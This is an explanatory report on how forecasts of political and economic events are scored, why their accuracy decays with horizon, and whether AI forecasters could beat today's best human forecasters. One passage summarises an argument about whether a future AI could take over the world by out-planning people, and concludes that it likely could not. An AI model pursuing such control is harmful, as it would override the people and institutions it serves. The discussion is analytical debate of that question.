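# Limits to predicting social, economic and strategic events

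## How forecasts are scored and what limits their accuracy

Forecasting social, economic and strategic events means assigning probabilities to things that people bring about, such as who wins an election, whether an economy shrinks or whether one state attacks another. Unlike the weather, voters, investors and generals can read forecasts and respond to them. They also sometimes hide their plans, and often have not made any yet. Forecasts of such events become less accurate as they reach further ahead, and after about a year many do little better than a historical average. Researchers disagree about how much of this lost accuracy a more capable forecaster, human or artificial, could recover. The answer depends on how one scores a forecast and what one means by "the best possible score."

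### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters work with questions that a named source will settle, because vague predictions cannot be scored. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tests AI forecasters on events whose outcomes are already public. A typical question, dated July 1, 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The Office for National Statistics release of August 13 settles it. The time between making a forecast and learning the outcome is the forecast horizon, here about six weeks. The forecaster answers with a probability p, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

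The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − y)² averaged over many questions, where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

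The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. Honesty is the best policy, and statisticians call a rule with this feature strictly proper. The plain distance between p and y lacks it. As Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, show, a forecaster who wants to minimise plain distance should jump to 0% or 100% as soon as belief departs from 50%.

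Even a proper scoring rule rewards honesty only in expectation, so a forecaster who wants to come first may prefer to gamble. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who must answer many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster would hedge on every question. A gambler would pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain, failing completely half the time but having an excellent chance of finishing first the other half.

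Brier scores come on two scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 2. This report uses the 0-to-1 scale from here on, as do many reports on AI forecasting, including *AIA Forecaster* (2025). Brier's original 1950 formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), which sets out the rules of the public forecasting site GJ Open, uses the original formula and scores the 70% forecast that came true at 0.18. *Compromising improves forecasting* (Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami, 2023), which reanalysed data from a US government tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, also uses it, so a 50–50 answer scores 0.5. A score of 0.3 is therefore worse than a 50–50 answer on the 0-to-1 scale but much better than one on the 0-to-2 scale, and anyone comparing studies has to check which scale each one uses.

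ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasters, now also reports the Brier Index, calculated as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. Superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, or an index of 70.6%. The index is different from the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that did not would be on the right side every time but have an index of only 51%. Kučinskas and colleagues describe the index as strictly proper, like the Brier score. But a reader of their post pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a strictly proper measure. The problem fades when the Brier score is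 averaged over many questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score combines measures of two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

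Suppose Anna and Ben forecast the same hundred events, of which thirty happen. Anna gives every event a 30% chance. She is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all between likely and unlikely events, and her Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). Ben sorts the events into a likely group and an unlikely group of fifty each; twenty-five events happen in the likely group and five in the unlikely one. If he gives the groups chances of 50% and 10%, he scores 0.17. If he instead gives them 80% and 0%, he scores 0.22, slightly worse than Anna, because his overconfidence raises his score by more than sorting the events lowered it.

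*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* points out that an overconfident forecaster can still score well by separating questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No well enough. That may be fine for ranking forecasters, but someone weighing a 20% chance of war against the cost of an evacuation needs the probability itself to be accurate.

The standard formulas for splitting a Brier score into these parts are meant for long runs of the same kind of event, such as rain or no rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018) note in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that these formulas do not readily apply to tournaments that mix topics and time horizons and let people revise their answers. Most of the evidence about political forecasting comes from such tournaments.

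### Three meanings of "no better than chance"

A report that experts did no better than chance suggests a comparison with a coin flip, which scores 0.25. For rare events, that score is very easy to beat. Suppose that 5% of countries on a watch list have a coup in a given year. An analyst who scores 0.10 on them does much better than a coin flip, but someone who knows nothing about the countries and forecasts 5% for each one scores 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, less than half the analyst's error. The historical frequency of a kind of event is its base rate, and always forecasting a base rate b gives an expected score of b(1 − b).

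The same formula explains why averages over mixed sets of questions can mislead. Knowing more than the base rate can improve the score by at most 0.0475 on average for questions from the 5% class, but by up to 0.25 for evenly balanced questions. Paleka and colleagues therefore object that Brier scores give too much weight to performance on questions with a high base rate. Comparing an average of 0.10 on one set of questions with 0.15 on another is also little help in judging who forecasts better.

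Another baseline is to forecast that nothing will change. One question in the tournament that Ferreiro and colleagues reanalysed was whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through January 31, 2012. He was president when the question opened, so a forecaster with no view on Congolese politics could have answered that he would stay. This forecast is often very strong over short horizons, because most governments survive any given month.

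A forecast can do better than answering 50% every time and still do worse than the base rate. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* compared ways of predicting whether published experiments would replicate when other researchers repeated them. On 18 studies in experimental economics, a prediction market (where traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability) scored 0.243, where lower is better. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, and about 2% worse than answering every question with the share of studies that did replicate. The sample is small, and the base rate had the benefit of hindsight because nobody knew that share in advance.

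A crowd's existing forecast is a harder baseline to beat than any of these. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared several AI systems with a rule that used no language model. The rule repeated the crowd's estimate where one existed and used a historical frequency elsewhere. On 400 ForecastBench questions, only the paper's own system beat the rule by a statistically significant margin.

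### Irreducible error

The expected score derived earlier, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), shows that there is a limit to how accurate forecasts can be. Let q now be the probability that a flawless reasoner would assign given the information set, which is everything the forecaster can observe at the time of the forecast. Better reasoning can remove the forecaster's own mistake, (p − q)², but it can't reduce q(1 − q). The average of q(1 − q) over many cases is the irreducible error.

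Forecast error is irreducible only relative to a particular set of information. On August 12, the day before the British growth figure came out, an outside economist forecasting it still faced some irreducible error, but a statistician who already had the finished table would have faced none.

The limit can be calculated exactly for an imaginary country that is always governed by one of two rival blocs, each in power for half of the country's history. Every month, the governing bloc stays in power with probability 0.95 and is replaced by the other with probability 0.05. The forecaster knows these probabilities and which bloc governs today.

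If power switches between two blocs with probability 0.05 each month, the probability q that the same bloc is in power after h months is more than 0.95^h, because the country may switch and then switch back. If today's state counts as +1 and the rival state as −1, the expected value after one month is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Each further month multiplies it by 0.9, so after h months it is 0.9^h. The expected value also equals 2q − 1, so q = 0.5(1 + 0.9^h), and the best attainable Brier score is q(1 − q) = 0.25(1 − 0.9^(2h)).

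| Months ahead | Chance of the same state | Best attainable Brier score | Score for "nothing changes", stated as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.136 |
| 6 | 0.766 | 0.179 | 0.234 |
| 12 | 0.641 | 0.230 | 0.359 |
| 24 | 0.540 | 0.248 | 0.460 |

One month ahead, a forecast that is certain nothing will change is almost unbeatable. An expert who scored 0.10 at that range would beat both a constant 50% forecast and the base rate, which each score 0.25 in this country, but would have twice the error of someone who assumed no change. From the seventh month on, being certain of no change does worse than a 50% forecast. The best forecast never does worse than 50%, but by the second year it is barely better.

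More computing cannot improve the scores in the third column, because the forecaster already has the true probabilities. The country's earlier history adds nothing to them, since the chance of a switch is the same every month whatever came before. Observing a cause of the switches would help. Suppose that each one begins with a quarrel inside the ruling party, which an insider can see a month before the government falls. The insider's error at one month drops to zero. At twelve months, though, the insider's error is 0.225, the same as an outsider's at eleven months and only slightly below the outsider's 0.230 at twelve. If the quarrel were visible six months ahead, the insider's twelve-month error would fall to 0.179. In this country, early warning delays the rise in error by the length of the warning, but the error then rises just as fast.

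### Forecastability and its decay

Information theory gives the general version of this. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, works with a different penalty, the logarithmic loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under this penalty, the average loss of someone who knows only the base rate is the entropy of the outcome, H(Y), a standard measure of uncertainty. The lowest average loss for someone who uses the information set I is the conditional entropy, H(Y | I). The difference,

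H(Y) − H(Y | I),

is the mutual information between the present evidence and the future outcome. Catt calls it forecastability, and it equals the largest improvement on the base rate that any method can achieve. The identity is not new. Catt credits earlier work on climate prediction with establishing it and develops what follows when one computes it separately for each horizon.

In the two-state country, forecastability is 0.49 nats at one month (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), 0.040 at twelve months and 0.003 at twenty-four. Mutual information exactly equals the best possible gain only under logarithmic loss, but it also gives a useful upper bound for Brier scores. Pinsker's inequality implies that the best forecast differs from the base rate, on average, by at most the square root of half the forecastability. At 0.003 nats, that limit is about four percentage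 points, which matches the 54% in the table.

How fast forecastability falls with the horizon depends on the process. Catt's simplest case is a series in which each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise. Its forecastability at horizon h is −½ log(1 − φ^(2h)). With φ = 0.3, it is 0.047 nats at one step and almost zero at two. With φ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.16 nats at one step, 0.22 at ten and 0.02 at thirty. (Catt's text states higher values at ten and thirty steps, which do not match the formula.) Forecastability does not always fall steadily. In a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, it drops from 0.14 nats at one month to almost nothing near six, then rises to about half a nat at twelve. Political events can also follow a calendar, and an analyst may know more about the month of a scheduled election than about the months before it.

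Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, therefore recommends choosing the smallest gain that would justify the effort, and modelling only the horizons where forecastability exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, the two-state country would be worth modelling up to seven months ahead.

### Why processing the same evidence harder does not help

A cleverer analysis cannot raise forecastability. Whatever an analyst computes from the evidence, whether an index, a summary or the output of an enormous simulation, is a function of that evidence. Anyone who has the evidence and could do the computation themselves learns nothing more about the future from the result. The result can therefore have at most as much mutual information with the outcome as the evidence does, and it has less if the analyst discarded something relevant. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.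 Catt calls its consequence for forecasters "complexity futility", meaning that a more elaborate method can reduce only the forecaster's own error.

New evidence can make a series usefully predictable at more horizons without any change in the series itself. In a hypothetical example, Catt starts with a series that a forecaster can usefully predict at seven horizons. Adding an outside indicator that leads the series by six to eight months raises that number to ten.

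All of this proves that accuracy has a ceiling for every question and every information set, but calculating that ceiling is much harder than proving it exists. Catt's method of estimating forecastability works best on a single series with at least 200 observations, using no more than three past values at a time, and a regime change in the data can make the estimate worthless. Within that range the estimates do seem informative. In Catt's companion study of more than 42,000 series, forecast errors were lower where estimated forecastability was higher, at five of the six data frequencies. But many political events, such as nuclear crises, are too rare to provide 200 comparable observations, and for most political questions nobody can calculate the ceiling to check how close experts have come to it.

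### Information-limited and computation-limited questions

The value of evidence to a forecaster depends on what the forecaster can work out from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider encrypted messages from an opponent. By the standard measure, mutual information, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because a computer with unlimited power could decrypt them. But they are useless to an analyst who cannot break the code. They therefore define usable information as how much the evidence improves the best predictor within a restricted class, such as the predictors a given reader or program could use. Decrypting the messages leaves the mutual information unchanged but raises the usable information from about zero to a large amount.

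A question is information-limited when new evidence might improve the forecast but more thinking about the available evidence would not. It is computation-limited when the available evidence would support a better forecast than anyone has yet worked out. Computation here means any kind of reasoning, from arithmetic to interpreting a speech well. The two-state country is purely information-limited. The intercepted messages are computation-limited until someone has read them all, after which the forecast is limited by missing information about whatever the opponent has not written down.

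Whether forecast error is irreducible depends on what the observer knows and can compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a secret seed into a long string of digits. Without the seed, an observer with realistic computing power cannot distinguish a strong generator's output from true randomness. If such a generator drove the switches in the two-state country, every forecaster would still score 0.230 at twelve months and would reasonably call the error irreducible. Yet an unlimited computer with a long enough record could recover the seed and predict every change of government. Chaotic systems are a milder case. The paper notes that an observer cannot predict their exact state far ahead but can still learn how often each kind of state occurs. In forecasting terms, the base rate can still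 be known when the exact outcome cannot be predicted.

A mediocre record is not enough to show which limit is at work. If another forecaster with the same documents reliably does better, the question was computation-limited for the person who did worse. If no method gets past about the same score, the most natural explanation is missing information. That explanation could still be wrong, because forecasters who learned from the same books can overlook the same things, and there may be a better reading of the evidence that none of them has tried.

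## The view that no forecaster can do much better than the best today

Some researchers think that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit, so that even a far more capable AI would do little better. Two claims support this view. The first is that parts of the future are unpredictable in principle, so that in the expected score (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the true probability, the irreducible error q(1 − q) is above zero. The second is that little improvement is still possible, because the best forecasters' own error, (p − q)², is already close to zero.

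Whether an event is predictable is a separate question from whether forecasts of it can get much better. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, but a gambler who thinks that half of all rolls are sixes could forecast much better by learning that the chance is one in six. Sunsets are almost perfectly predictable, but nobody can improve much on the times in an almanac.

### Unpredictable in principle

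The philosopher Karl Popper argued for the first claim in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. His targets were theories, such as Marxism, whose supporters claim to have found laws that predict the next stage of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough 2021) sets out the argument in five steps. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and historicism, which depends on one, fails.

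The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defends it briefly by saying that people cannot know today what they will only know tomorrow. Someone in 1957 who understood how the internet would work would already have had the idea, so it would no longer have been a future discovery. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the population trends and farming methods of his day and could not allow for later discoveries about growing food.

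Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods (quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*). Roughly, if a machine worked out on Monday the answer it was going to reach on Friday, it would already have reached that answer on Monday.

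That proof covers only a predictor's own results. A teacher who already has the solution to a problem can predict what a good student will find, and an AI far ahead of human scientists might predict their discoveries in the same way. It still could not predict its own discoveries, which would then help shape history.

Forecasters also usually need to know only how likely a discovery is, not what it will consist of. A forecaster can give a new vaccine a 20% chance of approval by 2030 by counting how often vaccines at the same stage of testing have succeeded, without knowing how to make one. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* raises a more basic objection to Popper's argument. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but do not know now, so nobody can have it now. The definition does not establish how much of it there will be, or that it will upset any particular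 prediction. A Marxist could accept Popper's argument and still maintain that the fall of capitalism is one of the things people can know in advance. The column does predict that surprising discoveries will keep changing history, but because they always have, not because logic requires it.

Popper claimed less than his conclusion suggests. In the same preface, he accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and he limited his refutation to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. Those include much of what will happen by 2100, but the growth of knowledge has very little effect on whether a coalition government survives until March.

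The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave reasons in *After Virtue* (1981) that apply to such short-range questions too. According to Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a course outline of the book, he named four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The first is the invention of new concepts, for much the same reason Popper gave. The second is that people cannot be sure of decisions they have yet to make. The third is that social life resembles a game in which the players know only part of what is going on and exploit each other's ignorance. The fourth is that some events depend on pure accident.

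MacIntyre still thought human affairs were partly predictable. People keep to schedules, many statistics stay stable from year to year, and natural and social conditions have regular effects. He thought that people need enough regularity to plan their lives but also want to remain individuals whom others cannot fully predict. The generalisations of social science are therefore like proverbs, which are useful but have exceptions that nobody can list in advance.

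These are good reasons to expect some irreducible error in almost every political forecast, but they do not show how large it is. A prime minister who has not decided whether to call an early election cannot announce her decision, but an adviser who has watched her for twenty years might still rightly say 80% where a newspaper reader would say 50%. Nobody can foresee the day of a president's stroke, but his age and medical history allow a better estimate of the odds than a guess. MacIntyre's argument is compatible with either large gains or almost none from knowing more or reasoning better.

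### Why more intelligence might gain little

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the second claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think speed is an important human limitation and explains why computers are so much better than people at chess. But they argue that most real work does not require fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation, so they expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few tasks. In many other areas, including geopolitical forecasting, they think that irreducible error is high and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.

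As with the die, a high irreducible error does not show that people are close to it. That part of the claim needs its own evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer a prediction that others can check. They admit that the prediction needs to be more precise, because they are unsure how much to allow for well-known but minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. The size of that allowance could decide whether they turn out to be right. In the earlier example of Anna and Ben, Ben's overconfidence alone raised his Brier score from 0.17 to 0.22. An AI that knew no more than Ben but corrected such errors would beat him comfortably.

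In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, two other computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, explain why the limit might matter most for long-range plans. They ask whether a future AI could take control of the world by out-planning everyone. They grant that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but they think extra skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one looks. A sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple rule by a wide margin over a short period. Over longer periods, chance events and many other people's choices accumulate until even the best forecaster does no better than the rule.

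In the imaginary two-state country, likewise, the best possible forecast beats the base rate by 0.20 Brier points at one month but by only 0.02 at twelve. Barak and Edelman also cite Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on superforecasters. He advises forecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, which a rule of thumb can settle, and "cloud-like" ones, on which even fancy statistical models fail, and to work on those in between. Popper had drawn the same contrast between clocks and clouds, and thought that most of the world was cloudlike.

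Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with one run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage. They cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests, on which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. The doctors earned only a third as much as those chief executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leading a large organisation, its leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

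This is weak evidence about AI because boards and voters choose leaders for many qualities besides foresight, and the scores of Swedish men cannot show what happens far above the human range. The same data also suggest the opposite, since chief executives of larger companies scored higher. Their scores were about 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest companies, about 0.6 at medium-sized ones and 0.85 at the largest.

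The argument about horizons is stronger, but Barak and Edelman drew their curve only as an illustration and did not estimate how many months ahead the advantage disappears in politics or business. Leaders also do not have to forecast a whole decade at once. A company that forecasts one month ahead slightly better than its rivals, and revises its plans every month, could be well ahead of them after ten years without ever having made a good ten-year forecast. MacIntyre thought organisations succeed through this kind of flexibility, which he valued above accurate prediction.

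Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist, also expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting, but he expects it to become wildly superhuman at most other things. The blogger Scott Alexander had called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a "great test case" in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He reasoned that if AI forecasts level off near the best people, the same might happen in persuasion and research, at least for a while, and that if they go far beyond the best people, other skills may follow. Reeves's July 2026 reply, AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, rejects this inference. He gives the example of Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. No AI will ever play it better than a child does, but this doesn't show that AI is unimpressive.

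Reeves's reason is that most of what people want to forecast is about as hard to predict as next month's weather. For example, a game between two top teams is roughly a coin flip. Knowing which team is at home helps a little, and studying the star players' social media posts might help slightly more. Reeves writes that not even a superintelligence could do much better than a very simple rule. He takes this back in a footnote, saying that it may not hold for an actual superintelligence and that he means the next couple of years. His claim is therefore about how much AI forecasters will improve soon, and it leaves open how much any forecaster could improve eventually.

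### Markets against simple models

Reeves bases his case on a study he co-wrote sixteen years earlier. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with much cheaper methods on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. In theory, markets should be very hard to beat, because anyone with a better method could make money by betting on it, and the bets would move the price until the advantage was gone.

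For football, the crudest alternative was a baseline that gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams had won 58% of past games. A slightly better model added each team's recent record. It estimated the home team's chance as

0.58 + (R_A − R_B)/2,

where R_A and R_B are the shares of their last 16 games that the home and away teams had won. A home team with 12 wins against a visitor with 4 would get 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 83%. The model has no information about injuries, weather or tactics.

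The baseline for films predicted that each would take $8.1 million in its opening weekend. The better model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before release. The rival market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money. Goel and colleagues used its prices from the day before each release.

| Root-mean-square error | Football, final margin in points | Football, chance of home win | Baseball, chance of home win | Films, log of opening revenue |
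|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| Simple model | 13.7 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Market | 13.3 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error. The often-repeated 3% for football is the difference between errors of 13.7 and 13.3 points in predicting the final margin, and does not mean that the market picked 3% more winners. For forecasts of who will win, the root-mean-square error is the square root of the Brier score, so the market's Brier score was about 0.21, the simple model's 0.22 and the baseline's 0.24.

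The 6% for films is the difference between the simple model's error of 0.69 and the market's error of 0.65, measured on the natural logarithm of revenue. This means the model typically missed by a factor of 2.0 and the market by a factor of about 1.9, while the baseline missed by a factor of 6.7. If a film took $8.1 million, a typical miss would be a forecast of $4.2 million or $15.5 million by the market, and $4.1 million or $16.1 million by the model.

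Even a very cheap poll did well. Goel and colleagues recruited people through a website for odd jobs, paid them three cents per football forecast whether or not it was right, and averaged the answers of those who felt confident. The averaged forecasts were worse calibrated than the market's, but their overall error was 0.47, the same as the simple model's.

Goel and colleagues also checked whether the football market was missing something obvious by adjusting its forecasts for which teams were playing, but the error stayed at 13.3 points. They concluded that extra information brings steeply diminishing returns and that prediction may have rather severe limits. They argued that a few percentage points of accuracy would seldom matter to governments or companies, because the events that concern them are infrequent and a forecast is only one part of their decisions.

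The diminishing returns are well established for these games and films. The severe limits are less certain, because the study compared methods with one another and not with the best possible forecast. If a market and a simple model have nearly equal errors, both could be close to the limit, or both could be missing the same things. The theory of efficient markets supports the first explanation, but only for information bettors had and methods they could use. The film prices came from the day before release, so they are no guide to forecasts made months ahead. In a blog post with the same title as the study, *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel (2010) allowed that markets might have a larger advantage in other fields.

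### Is sport a fair test?

Alexander answered Reeves in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, first by measuring the market's advantage differently. Adding the teams' records to the football baseline cut the error by 0.8 points, and going from that model to the market cut it by another 0.4. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points in the game score.) The market's improvement was therefore half as large as the improvement from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were, which sounds much more impressive than 3%.

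The same measure gives a different result for films, where the simple model cut the baseline's error by 1.21 and the market cut it by a further 0.04, about a thirtieth as much. Alexander explains that the simple model already distinguished blockbusters from independent films and accounted for how many people were interested in each, which left little for the market to add. That is a fair description, but it is also what Reeves means by diminishing returns.

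Alexander's second point is that sports leagues try to keep results uncertain, because nobody would watch a contest that the tallest player always won. Salary caps and draft systems keep teams evenly matched, so even a large advance in forecasting skill can only produce a small gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and recalculated their results for games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. The baseline did worse on these games, with an error of 15.1 points. The simple model's error was 13.5, against 13.2 for the Las Vegas market and 13.0 for another betting market, so the markets still had only a small advantage. Films are also a problem for this argument, since no organization keeps them evenly matched.

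The test on lopsided games did not convince Alexander, because forecasts of world events look so different from forecasts of sports. In the sports data, the market's Brier score was about 0.04 better than a constant 50% guess. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where most of the questions he considered were geopolitical, professional forecasters beat the same guess by 0.13. This was already about three times the improvement that would be possible if the sports result applied directly to world events.

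This shows that the figures from sport are not an upper limit for politics, but it does not show how much of the 0.13 comes from skill. Alexander calls the 50% guess a "base rate", but a true base rate can be far more accurate. If only 14% of a set of questions resolved Yes, answering 14% every time would also beat the guess by 0.13. Alexander's example of an easy question is whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and almost anyone would score well on it. A large gap between professionals and a coin flip also does not show how far the professionals are from the best possible score. Alexander thought it about 70% likely that AI will go far beyond them, although he too warned against expecting miracles.

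He also suggested that some questions are the opposite of a sports match, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He argued that someone who understood both AI and economics well enough could know almost everything there is to know about the answer, barring something like an asteroid strike. Popper's argument applies far better to this question than to football, because the answer depends partly on what researchers will discover before 2050, and a forecaster could not work all of that out today without making the discoveries first.

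## The view that a more capable forecaster has room to improve

Someone who expects AI to go well beyond today's best forecasters can accept that chance plays a large part in politics and still think that much of the remaining error comes from forecasters themselves. On this view, the (p − q)² term described earlier is still large because people misjudge the evidence they have. They also read only a little of the evidence that exists, so a forecaster who read more would have a better information set and a lower irreducible error.

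### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong in human forecasts. It illustrates its model with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads.

A forecaster who is asked whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, and has seen neither toss, should say 25%. One who has seen the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. This variation counts as information because it is correlated with the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased, and will say 60% after a first head. A noisy forecaster has seen the first toss and a toss from an unrelated game, and mistakes them for the two tosses in question. This forecaster says 100% if both were heads and 0% otherwise.

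The Brier scores show how much each fault worsens the forecasts. A forecaster who has seen nothing and always says 25% scores 0.19, and one who uses the first toss properly scores 0.125. The biased forecaster who has seen the first toss scores 0.13, only slightly worse. The noisy forecaster scores 0.25, which is worse than the forecaster who has seen nothing.

Noise is also the easiest fault to remove, by averaging forecasts. Suppose a hundred noisy forecasters have all seen the first toss, but each has mixed in a different irrelevant one. After a first head, about half say 100% and half say 0%, so their average is close to the correct 50%, and the average scores about 0.125. Averaging doesn't help if all hundred believe the coin favours heads, or if they have all mixed in the same irrelevant toss. It also can't combine what different forecasters know. If half of them saw only the first toss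 and half only the second, and both were heads, everyone would say 50% and the average would be 50%, although between them they know that both tosses were heads.

In the model, a real event occurs if Z*, a running total of everything that bears on the outcome, is above zero. The total includes things that have not happened yet. Each forecaster works from Z, an imperfect version of Z*.

- Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*.
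- Information is the covariance of Z and Z*. It runs from 0, for someone who knows only the base rate, to 1, for someone who knows everything.
- Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance.

The forecaster then states the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Without that assumption, nobody could separate the three parts, because forecasters who knew how noisy they were would correct for it. In this model, overconfidence is a form of noise, and "bias" means only a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low.

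### How superforecasters differ from other people

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for the US government tournament of 2011 to 2015. They used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and worded each so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. For each question, they used the forecasts in place 30 days before the answer was known. Every year the project gave its top 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster" and put them in teams with each other. On 140 questions, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for people who worked alone without training.

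Satopää and colleagues attribute about half of the superforecasters' estimated advantage over the untrained group to less noise, a third to less bias and a sixth to more information. (As shares of the untrained group's expected score, these are 23.5%, 15.0% and 8.1%.) The proportions are nearly the same when superforecasters are compared with trained teams. Even a tutorial designed to reduce bias improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters' advantage comes more from discipline than from interpreting the news unusually well.

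The published estimates can also give a rough idea of how much the superforecasters could still improve. The table shows the expected Brier score from the model's formula, first with those estimates and then with bias and noise set to zero and information unchanged.

| | Bias | Information | Noise | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.24 |
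| The same, without bias or noise | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| The same, without bias or noise | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |

On these figures, ordinary volunteers had enough information to match the superforecasters if they had used it without bias or noise. Removing bias and noise from the superforecasters' forecasts would lower their expected score by much less, about 0.03, and they would need more information to improve further. If their information also rose from 0.60 to 0.70, their expected score would fall to about 0.09.

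These numbers are rough. The model overstates both groups' error by about 0.05, and Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that its noise term may absorb faults in the model itself. More importantly, an information level of 1 means omniscience, so the distance from 0.60 to 1 includes both evidence that superforecasters overlooked and evidence that did not exist yet. The model cannot separate these, and the two camps disagree about how much there is of each.

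### What averaging can do for a machine

An AI system can make the same forecast from scratch a hundred times and average the answers, which a person cannot do because they remember their earlier forecasts. This looks like an ideal way to remove noise.

Averaging forecasts from a human crowd already provides much of this benefit. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied the same model to crowd forecasts from the tournament and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals forecasting 30 days ahead, less noise improved the Brier score by 0.07, but the averages lost 0.02 of that because they were too close to 50% and diluted information that only some people had. Noise reduction mattered less in crowds of teammates, whose forecasts had less noise to begin with. An AI that averages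 its own runs should therefore be compared with the averaged forecasts of a team of good forecasters, since beating one of them alone would prove less.

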